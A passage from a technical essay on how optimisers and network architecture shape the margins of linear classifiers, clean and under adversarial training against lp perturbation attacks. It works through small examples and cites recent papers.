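In the example with a single training point, a bad initialisation can affect the weights for a very long time. Suppose gradient descent starts at w = (0, 5), which already classifies the point correctly, with a step size of 1. In the limit, the first weight should be twice the second. After a million steps, the loss is about 0.0000002, but the weights are about (4.2, 7.1), so the wrong feature still has the larger weight. Their ℓ2 margin is 1.88, while the maximum is 2.24. The two weights become equal only after about two trillion steps.

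The delay arises because the steps shrink with the gradient. Normalised steepest descent avoids this by moving a set distance at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. If it starts from the same point and moves a distance of 1/√t at step t, the weights reach about (1,788, 899) after a million steps, which is almost exactly the right direction. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proved that with steps of this kind the margin gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes about four times as many steps.

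Validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. As the weights grow, a classifier becomes more confident in both its wrong and right answers, so its loss on new data can rise while its error rate falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although their theorem doesn't cover such networks. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

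### Adam has two limits

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers in deep learning, is not a steepest descent method. It keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and changes each weight by an amount proportional to m/(√v + s). The stability constant s, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, prevents division by zero.

While the gradients are much larger than s, the ratio is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. Once they are much smaller than s, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. For the single training point, with the running averages switched off, the gradient has entries of size 2L and L, where L is the loss. The ratio of the two weights' step sizes is nearly 1 to 1 when L is 100 times s, 4 to 3 when L equals s, and nearly 2 to 1 when L is a hundredth of s.

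Earlier theorems about Adam seemed to conflict because they treated the constant s differently. When s = 0 and every step uses the whole training set, Adam maximises the ℓ1 margin, as sign descent does. With any fixed positive s, the gradients eventually become smaller than s, and Adam maximises the ℓ2 margin.

In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long each phase lasts. If the step size falls as 1/√t, Adam's updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to log(1/s)², when the classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ1 margin. The number of steps needed to raise its ℓ2 margin above that of any classifier with the largest ℓ1 margin grows as a power of 1/s. Lowering s from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ therefore multiplies the first number of steps by about four and roughly squares the second.

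The classifier lags behind the updates because its weights have already grown to a length proportional to log(1/s). Turning a long vector means moving it a distance comparable to its length, and by then the steps are tiny. In the single-point example with s = 10⁻⁸, a constant step size of 0.001 and no running averages, the loss falls to s after about 6,000 steps, when the weights are close to the direction (1, 1). Reaching the direction (3, 2), which is still short of (2, 1), takes about 7 quadrillion steps.

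Fan and Szepesvári's experiments show the same lag. They trained on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 points and 128 features, and lowered s to 10⁻¹¹. When Adam's update differed from a multiple of the gradient by only about 6%, the classifier's ℓ2 margin had moved 17% of the way from the best value possible for a classifier with the largest ℓ1 margin to the best value possible for any classifier. With default settings, the ℓ1 limit therefore usually describes full-batch Adam on separable data better than the ℓ2 limit does. Fan and colleagues likewise judge that the ℓ2 limit takes unrealistically long to appear.

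A designer could also change the constant during training. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) proves that shrinking it at a chosen exponential rate can select classifiers that lie between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions. The proof covers only Adam without its running averages, under a weighted exponential loss.

### Sampling changes Adam's preference

These results assume that every step uses the whole training set, but deep learning normally uses small batches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, analysed Adam with s = 0 and one example per step. They proved that on some datasets it converges to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, while full-batch Adam converges to the one with the largest ℓ1 margin on the same data.

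The difference comes from v. Suppose two examples have gradients of +3 and −2 for one weight, and +3 and +2 for another. The averages are 0.5 and 2.5, but full-batch Adam moves both weights at the same speed because it keeps only the signs. When the examples arrive one at a time, v averages the squares 9 and 4 for both weights, so Adam divides both average gradients by the same √v, about 2.5. The first weight now moves at a fifth of the speed of the second, as it would under gradient descent.

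The proof of ℓ2 convergence uses data in which all the features of an example have the same magnitude, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam then scales every weight's update by the same amount, so the update keeps the gradient's direction but not its magnitude. For general data, Baek and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam in which v averages over a very long time. They showed that, if its direction converges, it maximises a margin whose norm depends on the dataset, so we can't tell which attack it suits best without first looking at the data.

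Other optimisers depend less on the batch size. Gradient descent keeps its ℓ2 limit with small batches if its steps are small enough. Baek and colleagues proved that Signum, which applies sign descent to a running average of the gradient, keeps its ℓ1 limit at every batch size if the average is long enough.

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* proves that, for steepest descent more generally, such a running average (momentum) brings small-batch training close to the largest margin. The remaining gap shrinks to zero as the batch grows or the average lengthens. Without momentum, normalised steepest descent can fail to classify the training set correctly unless each step uses all of it. Periodically recomputing the full gradient to correct the steps restores the exact full-batch limit at any batch size, but slows convergence.

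### Spectral descent and Muon

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a weight matrix W with one row per class, and it chooses the class whose row gives the highest score. An optimiser can then measure its steps in matrix norms that have no useful counterpart for a single weight vector. Spectral descent uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The method splits the gradient into perpendicular singular directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the nonzero strengths to 1.

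Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent converges to the largest margin relative to the spectral norm of W, and that the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√t. Muon, a recent optimiser for large neural networks, applies the same operation to a running average of the gradient. The mini-batch theorem above also covers Muon, so on separable data Muon approaches the same margin, up to a gap that depends on the batch size and momentum.

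A large spectral-norm margin protects against ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2·ε times the spectral norm of W. If the spectral norm is 1 and the correct class leads every other class by at least γ on each training point, no ℓ2 attack smaller than γ/√2 succeeds on those points. Spectral descent makes this guaranteed radius as large as possible. The true radius depends on the differences between pairs of rows of W, so it may be larger than the guaranteed one, and another classifier may have a larger true radius. With two classes, spectral descent and gradient descent find the same decision boundary.

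None of these widely used optimisers generally favours the ℓ∞ margin. Gradient descent favours the ℓ2 margin, Adam leans towards the ℓ1 or ℓ2 margin or one that depends on the data, and Muon favours the spectral-norm margin. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, is the optimiser that suits ℓ∞ attacks. It is more familiar from boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss.

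### Large training margins and new data

All these theorems concern distances from the training points to the boundary. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the training set, and their synthetic data show that it can imply little about points farther away.

Their most extreme setting has about 3 training points and 100 features. The points each have a length of about 10 and are nearly at right angles to one another. The classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin therefore gives them roughly equal weight, and each lies about 10/√3, or 5.8, from the boundary. Its direction is about 82 degrees from that of the true classifier, so it mislabels about 46% of new clean inputs. Half of all new inputs lie within 0.67 of the boundary. An ℓ2 attack of size 1 would leave every training point correctly classified but make the classifier mislabel most of the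 new inputs it gets right when clean.

The margin is large here because three points in 100 dimensions are easy to separate, and it would be about as large if the labels were random. The same problem affects the matching optimiser's growing advantage, which was largest with the fewest training points, where the training margin is least informative about new data.

A small dual norm can still help on new data when there are enough examples, because it limits the Rademacher complexity of the robust classifiers. But with three examples, the confidence term in the resulting generalisation bound is already about 2.3 at the 95% level. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee, whichever norm the optimiser keeps small.

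## What does the optimiser decide once training is adversarial?

If a linear classifier trains on attacked examples and the attack is weaker than the dataset's margin, the final direction of the weights depends on two norms, one from the optimiser and one from the threat model. The threat model's norm matters more as the attack gets stronger, and it usually determines the direction alone when the attack's strength is close to the margin.

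### The limit under attack

Li and colleagues proved this for gradient descent. Suppose ε is below the dataset's margin and gradient descent minimises the robust exponential loss. The direction of the weights then converges to that of the vector that solves

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖p* ≥ 1 for every training example.

The left side of the constraint is the worst-case score. Gradient descent therefore finds the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that give every perturbed training point a score of at least 1. Setting ε = 0 recovers the limit of ordinary training.

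Geometrically, adversarial training replaces each training point with the set of its allowed perturbations, which for an ℓ∞ attack is a box of half-width ε. Gradient descent converges to the boundary that separates these boxes and lies as far from them as possible in Euclidean distance.

Tsilivis and colleagues extended the theorem from gradient descent to steepest descent in any ℓr norm. The limit then has the smallest ‖w‖r among the weights that satisfy the same constraint. Their result holds for every ℓp attack and every starting point, but it assumes infinitely small steps, which turn the algorithm into steepest flow. They assumed this because the robust loss contains a norm, and norms have kinks where the gradient is undefined. The ℓ1 norm, for example, has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

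### Why the proof carries over

The proof has the same four steps as the one for ordinary training, but uses worst-case scores instead of clean ones. Only the first step needs a new argument, because the attack changes whenever the weights change.

Let γ be the largest number such that some u with ‖u‖r = 1 gives every training point a worst-case score of at least γ. The current perturbations are the worst ones for the current weights w, and they can't lower u's scores more than the perturbations chosen against u itself. So u still gives every perturbed point a score of at least γ, and moving along u reduces the loss at a rate of at least γ times the loss. The remaining steps are the same as before and show that the smallest worst-case score divided by ‖w‖r approaches γ.

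### One norm from the optimiser and one from the attack

Li and colleagues also rewrote the limit in a form that separates the two influences. In the general version that Tsilivis and colleagues give, the same direction solves

minimise ‖w‖r + λ‖w‖p* subject to yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example.

The constraint now applies only to the clean training points, and the attack appears in the objective. The optimiser determines r, the attack determines p*, and λ sets their relative weight. The first-order conditions of the two problems match when λ = ε/γ. Since γ shrinks as ε grows, λ grows faster than linearly in ε. λ is zero without an attack and goes to infinity as ε approaches the dataset's margin.

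If the optimiser matches the attack, then r = p* and the quantity to minimise is (1 + λ)‖w‖p*, so λ no longer affects the solution. Coordinate descent therefore has the same limit under ℓ∞ attacks as on clean data, and the same is true of gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks. In these cases adversarial training can still change how fast the weights approach the limit.

When the norm an optimiser implicitly minimises does not match the attack, adversarial training changes the solution the optimiser converges to but only partly corrects the mismatch. For example, gradient descent under an ℓ∞ attack minimises ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁, which combines the ℓ₂ norm it minimises in standard training with the ℓ₁ norm that suits the attack.

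Adversarial training also narrows the range of margins that different optimisers can reach. Every classifier that fits the perturbed training points has an ℓp margin of at least ε, and none can exceed the dataset's margin. A badly matched optimiser could therefore lose up to three quarters of the attainable margin if ε is a quarter of the dataset's margin, but at most 5% if ε is 95% of it.

### One training point under attack

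For a linear classifier trained on the single point x = (2, 1) with label +1, the maximum ℓ∞ margin is 2. When both weights are positive, the worst ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 moves the point to (1.5, 0.5). Gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction (3, 1), instead of (2, 1) as in ordinary training. This raises the ℓ∞ margin from 1.67 to 1.75, which closes a quarter of the gap to the maximum. Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, so its direction stays at (1, 0), which has the maximum margin. Sign descent stays at (1, 1), with a margin of 1.5.

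Once ε exceeds 1, the attacker can reverse the sign of the second feature. Any nonzero weight on that feature then lowers the worst-case score, so gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign descent all end up in the direction (1, 0).

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give the general formula for gradient descent on a single training point under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε. The limiting weight on a feature of size |xⱼ| is proportional to |xⱼ| − ε if this is positive, and zero otherwise. So adversarial training can give weak features zero weight, whereas gradient descent on clean data would give weight to all of them.

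### Why the optimiser's influence grows and then vanishes

In this example, the ℓ∞ margin of gradient descent moves closer to that of coordinate descent as ε grows. The optimiser's influence on robustness can still increase at first. An attack of size ε removes a share of the clean score equal to ε divided by the margin, so a given difference in margin has a larger effect on the share lost when ε is larger. The table gives each optimiser's limiting direction and the share of the clean score lost to the attack.

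| ε | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), 0% | (2, 1), 0% | (1, 1), 0% |
| 0.5 | (1, 0), 25% | (3, 1), 28.6% | (1, 1), 33.3% |
| 0.75 | (1, 0), 37.5% | (5, 1), 40.9% | (1, 1), 50% |
| 1.5 | (1, 0), 75% | (1, 0), 75% | (1, 0), 75% |

Without an attack, the choice of optimiser makes no difference by this measure. The extra loss from using gradient descent instead of coordinate descent peaks at 3.8 percentage points near ε = 0.61 and returns to zero at ε = 1. For sign descent, the extra loss rises to almost 17 points just below ε = 1 and then disappears.

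The same two effects also occur on larger datasets. The attack multiplies any difference in the dual norm by ε, while training against it reduces that difference. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that when ε equals the dataset's margin, every classifier that still separates the perturbed points has the largest possible worst-case margin in every norm. That margin is zero, so maximising it in any norm does not favour one of these classifiers over another.

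Usually only one such classifier exists, as with (1, 0) here, and then every optimiser approaches it. Ties are an exception, as with the training point (2, 2), where all mixtures of positive weights have the same ℓ∞ margin. Gradient descent weights the two features equally at every ε below 2, while the theorem allows coordinate descent to end at any mixture. Exact ties should be rare when features take continuous values.

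### Gradient descent and coordinate descent in simulation

Tsilivis and colleagues compared the two optimisers under ℓ∞ attacks, using synthetic data with 512 features. A random "teacher" weight vector labelled random inputs. In the main comparisons, the teacher and the inputs each had either 512 nonzero entries or about 4. Training sets ranged from 64 to 1,024 examples.

For each training set, they first ran coordinate descent on clean data for 100,000 steps to estimate the largest separable radius, ε*. They then trained with both optimisers from zero, setting ε to various fractions of ε*, and measured robust accuracy on about 262,000 new examples at the same ε. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped each run when its robust training loss reached 0.001, or after 200,000 steps.

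With a dense teacher, dense inputs and few training examples, coordinate descent led by more than 20 percentage points at ε = ε*/4, as already described for small-ℓ1 learners. With a sparse teacher and dense inputs, it was ahead even without an attack, and its lead grew at ε = ε*/4. A diagonal linear network trained by gradient descent had the same advantages.

Averaged over training-set sizes, coordinate descent's lead grew as ε rose from zero to ε*/4. At much larger values of ε, the two optimisers' results became more alike, as the theorem predicts.

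The gap of more than 20 points with few examples may come from a stronger attack as well as from the shortage of data, because ε* is different for every training set. Adding examples can only lower a dataset's margin, so the smallest training sets tend to have the largest ε*, and an attack at a quarter of ε* is then stronger.

Coordinate descent also had drawbacks. With a dense teacher and dense inputs at ε = ε*/2, it had better robust accuracy than gradient descent but generalised less well on clean examples. Tsilivis and colleagues also found it hard to run at large ε. With sparse inputs and 1,024 examples, the margins were so small that robust training accuracy came close to 100% without reaching it, so those comparisons don't fully separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of how well the model fit the training data.

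### How slowly gradient descent approaches the limit

For general ℓp attacks, Li and colleagues proved that one minus the cosine of the angle between the current direction and its limit is at most of order 1/log t after t steps. The resulting bound on the distance between the two directions shrinks only as 1/√(log t). For ℓ∞ attacks, their proof also requires a step size that is exponentially small in the square root of the number of features.

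Feng and Paudice removed this restriction for ℓ∞ attacks and the logistic loss. They proved that gradient descent converges to the same limit with any constant step size, and that its distance from that limit shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t / ln t. Their proof splits the weights into a part along the limiting direction and a part perpendicular to it. The first grows at least as fast as ln t and the second no faster than ln ln t, so the perpendicular part becomes negligible by comparison.

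No analysis can improve this rate for all datasets, because Feng and Paudice found a dataset that attains it. Its two training points are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and ε = 0.25. When both weights are positive, the worst attack moves the points to (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). The limiting direction is (1, 0), because the second feature doesn't help classify the first point after the attack. But a positive second weight still helps with the second point, so each step increases that weight slightly. The second weight grows like ln ln t, while the first grows like ln t. The ratio of the second to the first is roughly 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

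### Attacks near the margin can speed up training

Under ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent has the same limit as in ordinary training, but Li and colleagues proved that it can converge much faster if ε is chosen well. They let ε approach the dataset's ℓ2 margin as the planned number of steps T increases. The error after T steps is then of order 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training.

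The attack helps the weights align with the maximum-margin direction by making them grow. As the weights get longer, the clean score rises at a rate of about γ₂, the dataset's ℓ2 margin, while the worst-case score rises at a rate of only γ₂ − ε. If ε is 95% of γ₂, the weights must be about 20 times as long to reach the same loss. Their component perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the weights as they grow.

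Li and colleagues compared adversarial and ordinary training on four points in the plane, with ε at 95% of the margin. Over 25,000 steps, adversarial training approached the limit much faster and also reduced the loss on clean examples faster, although its step size was ten times smaller. In small neural networks trained to tell handwritten 2s from 9s, adversarial training also fit the clean training images faster, but the speed-up was smaller in wider networks.

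This speed-up depends on knowing the dataset's margin quite accurately. If ε is too small, most of the benefit disappears, and if ε exceeds the margin, the robust loss has a finite minimum and the theorem no longer applies.

### The training loss can keep rising

On clean separable data, gradient descent with a large constant step size may increase the loss for a while, but after some point the loss only falls. Feng and Paudice proved that under ℓ∞ attacks the loss can rise infinitely often, even while it tends to zero.

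The point (2, 1) with ε = 1.5 helps to explain this. The second weight should be zero, but steps of finite size keep overshooting. When the weight is slightly below zero, the worst attack moves the training point to (0.5, 2.5), and a gradient descent step in that direction pushes the weight well above zero. The attacker then switches to lowering the second feature, to −0.5. If the step is exactly (0.5, 2.5), the worst-case score changes by about 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −1, so the loss goes up. The next few steps, in the direction (0.5, −0.5), lower the loss again but carry the second weight back below zero, where the cycle can start again.

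With many weak features, these jumps add up. For any ε below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice constructed a single training point on which the loss after T steps stays above a positive bound that depends only on ε, whatever constant step size is used. In ordinary training, by contrast, a step size proportional to T can reduce the loss to roughly 1/T².

The construction uses an extreme data point, with one feature of size 2 and 16T⁴ features of size 1/(4T²), so T = 100 requires 1.6 billion weak features. On any fixed dataset, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t in the long run. The theorem therefore rules out a single guarantee that covers all datasets, but it doesn't imply that adversarial training usually fails to make progress.

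### Faster methods

Dividing the step size by the current loss keeps the steps from shrinking with the gradient. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient descent with such steps approaches the largest worst-case margin at a rate of log n / T, where n is the number of training examples and T is the number of steps. This rate holds for ℓs attacks with 1 < s ≤ 2. For the same attacks, Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, improves the rate to log n / T². For finite s above 2, the accelerated method has a rate of log n / T.

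These rates come from treating adversarial training as a repeated game. One player chooses the classifier, another sets the weight of each training example, and each example has its own player who chooses its perturbation. A player's regret is how much worse they did than they would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. The faster the players' average regret falls, the faster the margin approaches its maximum.

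The difference in speed is large. After 10,000 steps, 1/T is 0.0001 while 1/ln T is still about 0.11. However, the theorems don't cover ℓ∞ attacks, the most common choice in practice, and they require a fairly weak attack. Gradient descent on clean data finds a classifier with some margin against the attack, and the radius ε must be less than half that margin, or at most a third for the accelerated method. This excludes the strongest attacks that leave the data separable, where the optimiser's influence should fade.

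Wang and colleagues also proved a rate of log n / T for some other steepest descent methods on clean data. The bound for steps measured in the ℓq norm contains a factor of 1/(q − 1), which becomes infinite at q = 1. The bound therefore doesn't cover coordinate descent, the optimiser that suits ℓ∞ attacks.

### Models trained for a finite time

Gradient descent approaches its limit so slowly that the limit can describe a trained model poorly. Starting at (0, 5) on the point (2, 1), which delayed ordinary training, also delays adversarial training. With the same loss and step size and an ℓ∞ attack of ε = 0.5, the weights are about (7.3, 7.4) after a million steps, although in the limit the first is three times the second. The ℓ∞ margin is about 1.50, compared with a limit of 1.75. Coordinate descent from the same start has a margin of about 1.62, compared with a limit of 2. The two margins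 differ by about 0.12, half the difference between their limits, and both still depend heavily on the starting weights.

Gradient descent can be just as slow on neural networks. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies ordinary training of a network with two ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The network classifies a single number and has only two training points, −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, which is 1 away from both. Gradient descent does move the boundary to 0, but for almost every initialisation that classifies both points correctly, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

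The slow rate is a bigger obstacle to an almost perfect margin than to a good one. Smorodinsky and colleagues trained from 10,000 random starts, and 2,368 of the runs learned to classify both points. They calculate that in about a tenth of these successful runs, getting within 1% of the best margin would require the difference between the two neurons' weights to reach about 100. Because that difference grows only like ln t, this would take an astronomical number of steps. Getting within 10% requires a difference of only about 10, which should take a few hundred thousand steps at their step size.

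The optimiser can also affect robustness before it reaches its limit. In the simulations of Tsilivis and colleagues, the gap of more than 20 points appeared in runs that stopped at a training loss of 0.001. Those runs started from zero, where even the first steps of the two optimisers differ, and their step sizes grew as the loss fell. The theorem correctly predicted which optimiser would produce the smaller dual norm, but it can't predict how large the difference will be when training stops.

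The theorem is harder to apply to Adam, which isn't a steepest descent method. Even on clean data, Adam's limit depends on its stability constant and on how it samples examples, and *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that it also depends on the learning-rate schedule. A designer who switches from gradient descent to Adam for adversarial training therefore can't infer the new norm from the choice of optimiser alone.

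## Can the architecture change robustness without changing what the model can express?

Rewriting a linear classifier's weights as functions of other parameters can lead gradient descent to a different classifier, with a different margin against attacks. The rewritten model can still express every linear classifier and nothing else, but a small step in the parameters now changes the weights differently. The size of the effect depends on the parameters' starting values and the optimiser as well as the architecture.

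### Why diagonal networks favour a small ℓ1 norm

In a diagonal linear network, where w = u₊² − u₋², many pairs of parameters produce the same weight. For example, u₊ = 3 and u₋ = 0 give a weight of 9, and so do u₊ = 5 and u₋ = 4, but the squares add up to 9 for the first pair and 41 for the second.

On a plain linear model, gradient descent favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm. On a diagonal network it favours parameters with a small ℓ2 norm, which has a different effect on w:

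1. For each feature, |u₊² − u₋²| ≤ u₊² + u₋², and the two sides are equal only if u₊ or u₋ is zero.
2. The smallest sum of squares that produces a weight wⱼ is therefore |wⱼ|.
3. Adding up the features, the smallest value of ‖u₊‖₂² + ‖u₋‖₂² that produces w is ‖w‖₁.

Tsilivis and colleagues applied this to adversarial training. They proved that the problem

minimise ½(‖u₊‖₂² + ‖u₋‖₂²) subject to yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖p* ≥ 1 for every training example

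is a disguised form of minimising ‖w‖₁ under the same constraints. The two optimal values differ only by the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the classifier. Coordinate descent on a plain linear model approaches the solution of the same ℓ1 problem. A diagonal network trained by gradient descent should therefore suit ℓ∞ attacks, and should suit ℓ1 attacks badly.

### The theorem behind it and its gap

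The argument so far assumes that adversarial training leads to parameters with the smallest ℓ2 norm. *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks* (Lyu and Zhu, 2022) supports this for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For diagonal networks the power is 2, since doubling u₊ and u₋ quadruples every weight. ReLU networks without intercepts are also homogeneous.

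Lyu and Zhu prove that, under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the direction of the parameters converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the parameters' ℓ2 norm while giving every perturbed example a score of at least 1. The theorem requires the robust loss to tend to zero and the attack on each example to stay the same when all the parameters grow by a common factor. Diagonal networks meet the second condition because the worst ℓ∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. The theorem also covers PGD and one-step gradient attacks on deep networks, and it doesn't require the data to be linearly separable.

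A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal. For example, with the training point (2, 1) labelled +1 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, the best diagonal network puts all its weight on the first feature and has an ℓ∞ margin of 2. A network that uses only the second feature is also a KKT point, although its margin is 1. The first-order conditions don't rule it out because the derivative of u² is zero at u = 0, so a small change in the unused parameter has no first-order effect.

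Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge this gap and believe that techniques Moroshko and colleagues developed in 2020 could prove convergence to the true ℓ1 solution when the data are robustly separable. Feng and Paudice credit later work with extending the theory to other linear networks and training dynamics. They cite a 2025 paper by Lyu and Zhu on a generalised margin and another by Lyu, Wang and colleagues on momentum in diagonal networks, but mention no proof that closes the gap.

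### How the weights move during training

The path of the weights shows why the bad KKT point is hard to reach in this example. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the robust loss with respect to wⱼ. When the steps are very small, u₊ changes at the rate −2u₊gⱼ and u₋ at the rate +2u₋gⱼ. The product u₊u₋ therefore stays constant. If every parameter starts at a, this product is always a², and

rate of change of wⱼ = −4(u₊² + u₋²)gⱼ = −4√(wⱼ² + 4a⁴) · gⱼ.

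While wⱼ is much smaller than a², the square root is nearly constant and the weight moves as it would under ordinary gradient descent. Once wⱼ is much larger than a², it moves at a speed proportional to its own size, so its growth compounds. The weight on the feature with the strongest gradient then becomes much larger than the others, much as it does under coordinate descent.

The starting value can't be zero, because the parameters would never move. A plain linear model has no such problem.

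For the training point (2, 1) with ε = 0.5, the equations have an exact solution under the exponential loss:

w₁ = 3w₂ + w₂³/a⁴.

If a is large, the last term is negligible and the weights follow the direction (3, 1), as in a plain linear model. If a is small, the last term dominates and the direction is close to (1, 0), the limit of coordinate descent. The table shows the weights when the robust loss reaches 0.001, the stopping point that Tsilivis and colleagues used in their simulations.

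| Starting value a | Weights | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (4.60, 0.004) | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | (4.58, 0.08) | 1.98 |
| 1 | (4.26, 1.04) | 1.80 |
| 10 | (4.14, 1.38) | 1.75 |

All four runs have the same limit, (1, 0), because w₂³ eventually outgrows w₂ whatever the value of a. But with a = 10, the first weight becomes ten times the second only when the loss has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁷⁸¹. No practical training run could reach a loss that small, so the ℓ1 limit is irrelevant for this network.

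### Starting values in regression

Under the squared loss, training stops at a finite point and the starting value has a permanent effect. Woodworth and colleagues worked this out in 2020 for ordinary training, and *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) restates their result. For a network that starts with every parameter at a, gradient descent with very small steps finds the exact fit that minimises

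Σⱼ [ wⱼ · arcsinh(wⱼ / 2a²) − √(wⱼ² + 4a⁴) ].

Up to a constant, each term is about wⱼ²/(4a²) when the weight is much smaller than a², which gives an ℓ2 preference. When the weight is much larger, the term is about |wⱼ| · (ln(|wⱼ|/a²) − 1). This approaches an ℓ1 preference as a shrinks, but slowly, because a appears inside a logarithm.

On the earlier single regression example, x = (1, 2) with target 1, a diagonal network with a = 10 ends almost exactly at (0.2, 0.4), the point a plain linear model reaches from zero. With a = 0.01, it ends at about (0.007, 0.496), close to the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, (0, 0.5).

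The step size matters too. Each update with step size η multiplies the product u₊u₋ by 1 − 4η²gⱼ². For moderate steps this factor is slightly below 1, so the network gradually behaves more as if it had started from a smaller value. The reduction differs between features because their gradients differ. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) likewise finds that training on clean data is biased towards a weighted ℓ1 norm and that the step size influences this bias.

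### Diagonal networks in simulation

In the simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, a diagonal network trained by gradient descent shared coordinate descent's advantage under ℓ∞ attacks with dense inputs. But this network also differed in initialisation and step size from the plain linear model trained by gradient descent. The plain model started from zero, and its step size grew as the loss fell. The diagonal network had a constant step size of 0.002, and all its parameters started at about 0.00003. With parameters that small, the same step size initially moves each weight about 130 million times less than in the plain model. Tsilivis and colleagues chose such a small starting value to make the ℓ1 preference appear sooner.

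The simulations therefore show that a diagonal network whose weights start near zero can be much more robust than a plain linear model. They don't show how much of the advantage would remain with larger starting weights, and the exact solution above suggests that large enough weights would remove it.

### Convolutional networks and Fourier attacks

A linear convolutional network slides filters over the input and combines the results in a final linear layer, with no nonlinearity in between. In the version that Faghri and colleagues analysed, each filter is as wide as the input and wraps around at the edges. This network can also express every linear function, because the filters can pass the input through unchanged and the final layer can apply any weights to it.

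The bias of a two-layer convolutional network is easiest to see after a Fourier transform, which describes a signal by the strength of its frequencies instead of its values at each position. Convolving two signals multiplies their Fourier coefficients frequency by frequency, so the network has one pair of parameters per frequency, and their product determines the weight on that frequency. The size of that product is at most half the sum of the two parameters' squared sizes. Because the Fourier transform preserves ℓ2 norms, keeping the ℓ2 norm of the filters small also keeps ‖ŵ‖₁ small, where ŵ is the Fourier transform of w. This favours predictors that use few frequencies, as Gunasekar and colleagues showed in a second 2018 paper, separate from their work on steepest descent.

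Faghri and colleagues concluded that because ‖ŵ‖₁ is small, these networks resist attacks that can change every Fourier coefficient by up to ε. They can still be very vulnerable to the usual ℓ∞ attack on pixels. Two classifiers for inputs with 1,024 pixels, each with an ℓ2 norm of 1, illustrate the difference.

| Classifier | ‖w‖₁ | ‖ŵ‖₁ | Shift from a pixel ℓ∞ attack | Shift from a Fourier ℓ∞ attack |
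|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all pixels | 32 | 1 | 32ε | ε |
| All weight on one pixel | 1 | 32 | ε | 32ε |

The first classifier uses only the zero frequency, which measures average brightness. An attacker who darkens every pixel by ε lowers its score by 32ε, the most that any classifier with the same ℓ2 norm can lose to a pixel attack. This change would exceed the limit of a Fourier attack of size ε, because it puts 32ε into a single coefficient. An ℓ2 attack of size ε moves either classifier's score by ε.

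The point (2, 1) gives the same contrast on a smaller scale. With only two features, ‖ŵ‖₁ equals √2 times the largest absolute weight, so a two-layer convolutional network converges to the direction (1, 1), with or without an ℓ∞ attack of ε = 0.5. On clean data, gradient descent can therefore reach all three classifiers in the earlier margin tables through a change of architecture: (2, 1) with a plain linear model, (1, 0) with a diagonal network and (1, 1) with a convolutional one. The convolutional network has the lowest ℓ∞ margin of the three, 1.5.

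The result for full-width filters doesn't apply to most convolutional networks in use, whose filters are only a few pixels wide. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* tests both kinds of filter, including in nonlinear networks, and links narrow filters to high-frequency adversarial perturbations. Faghri and colleagues also built an attack that limits each Fourier coefficient. Against adversarially trained deep CIFAR-10 networks, it found successful perturbations at both low and high frequencies.

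### What depth changes

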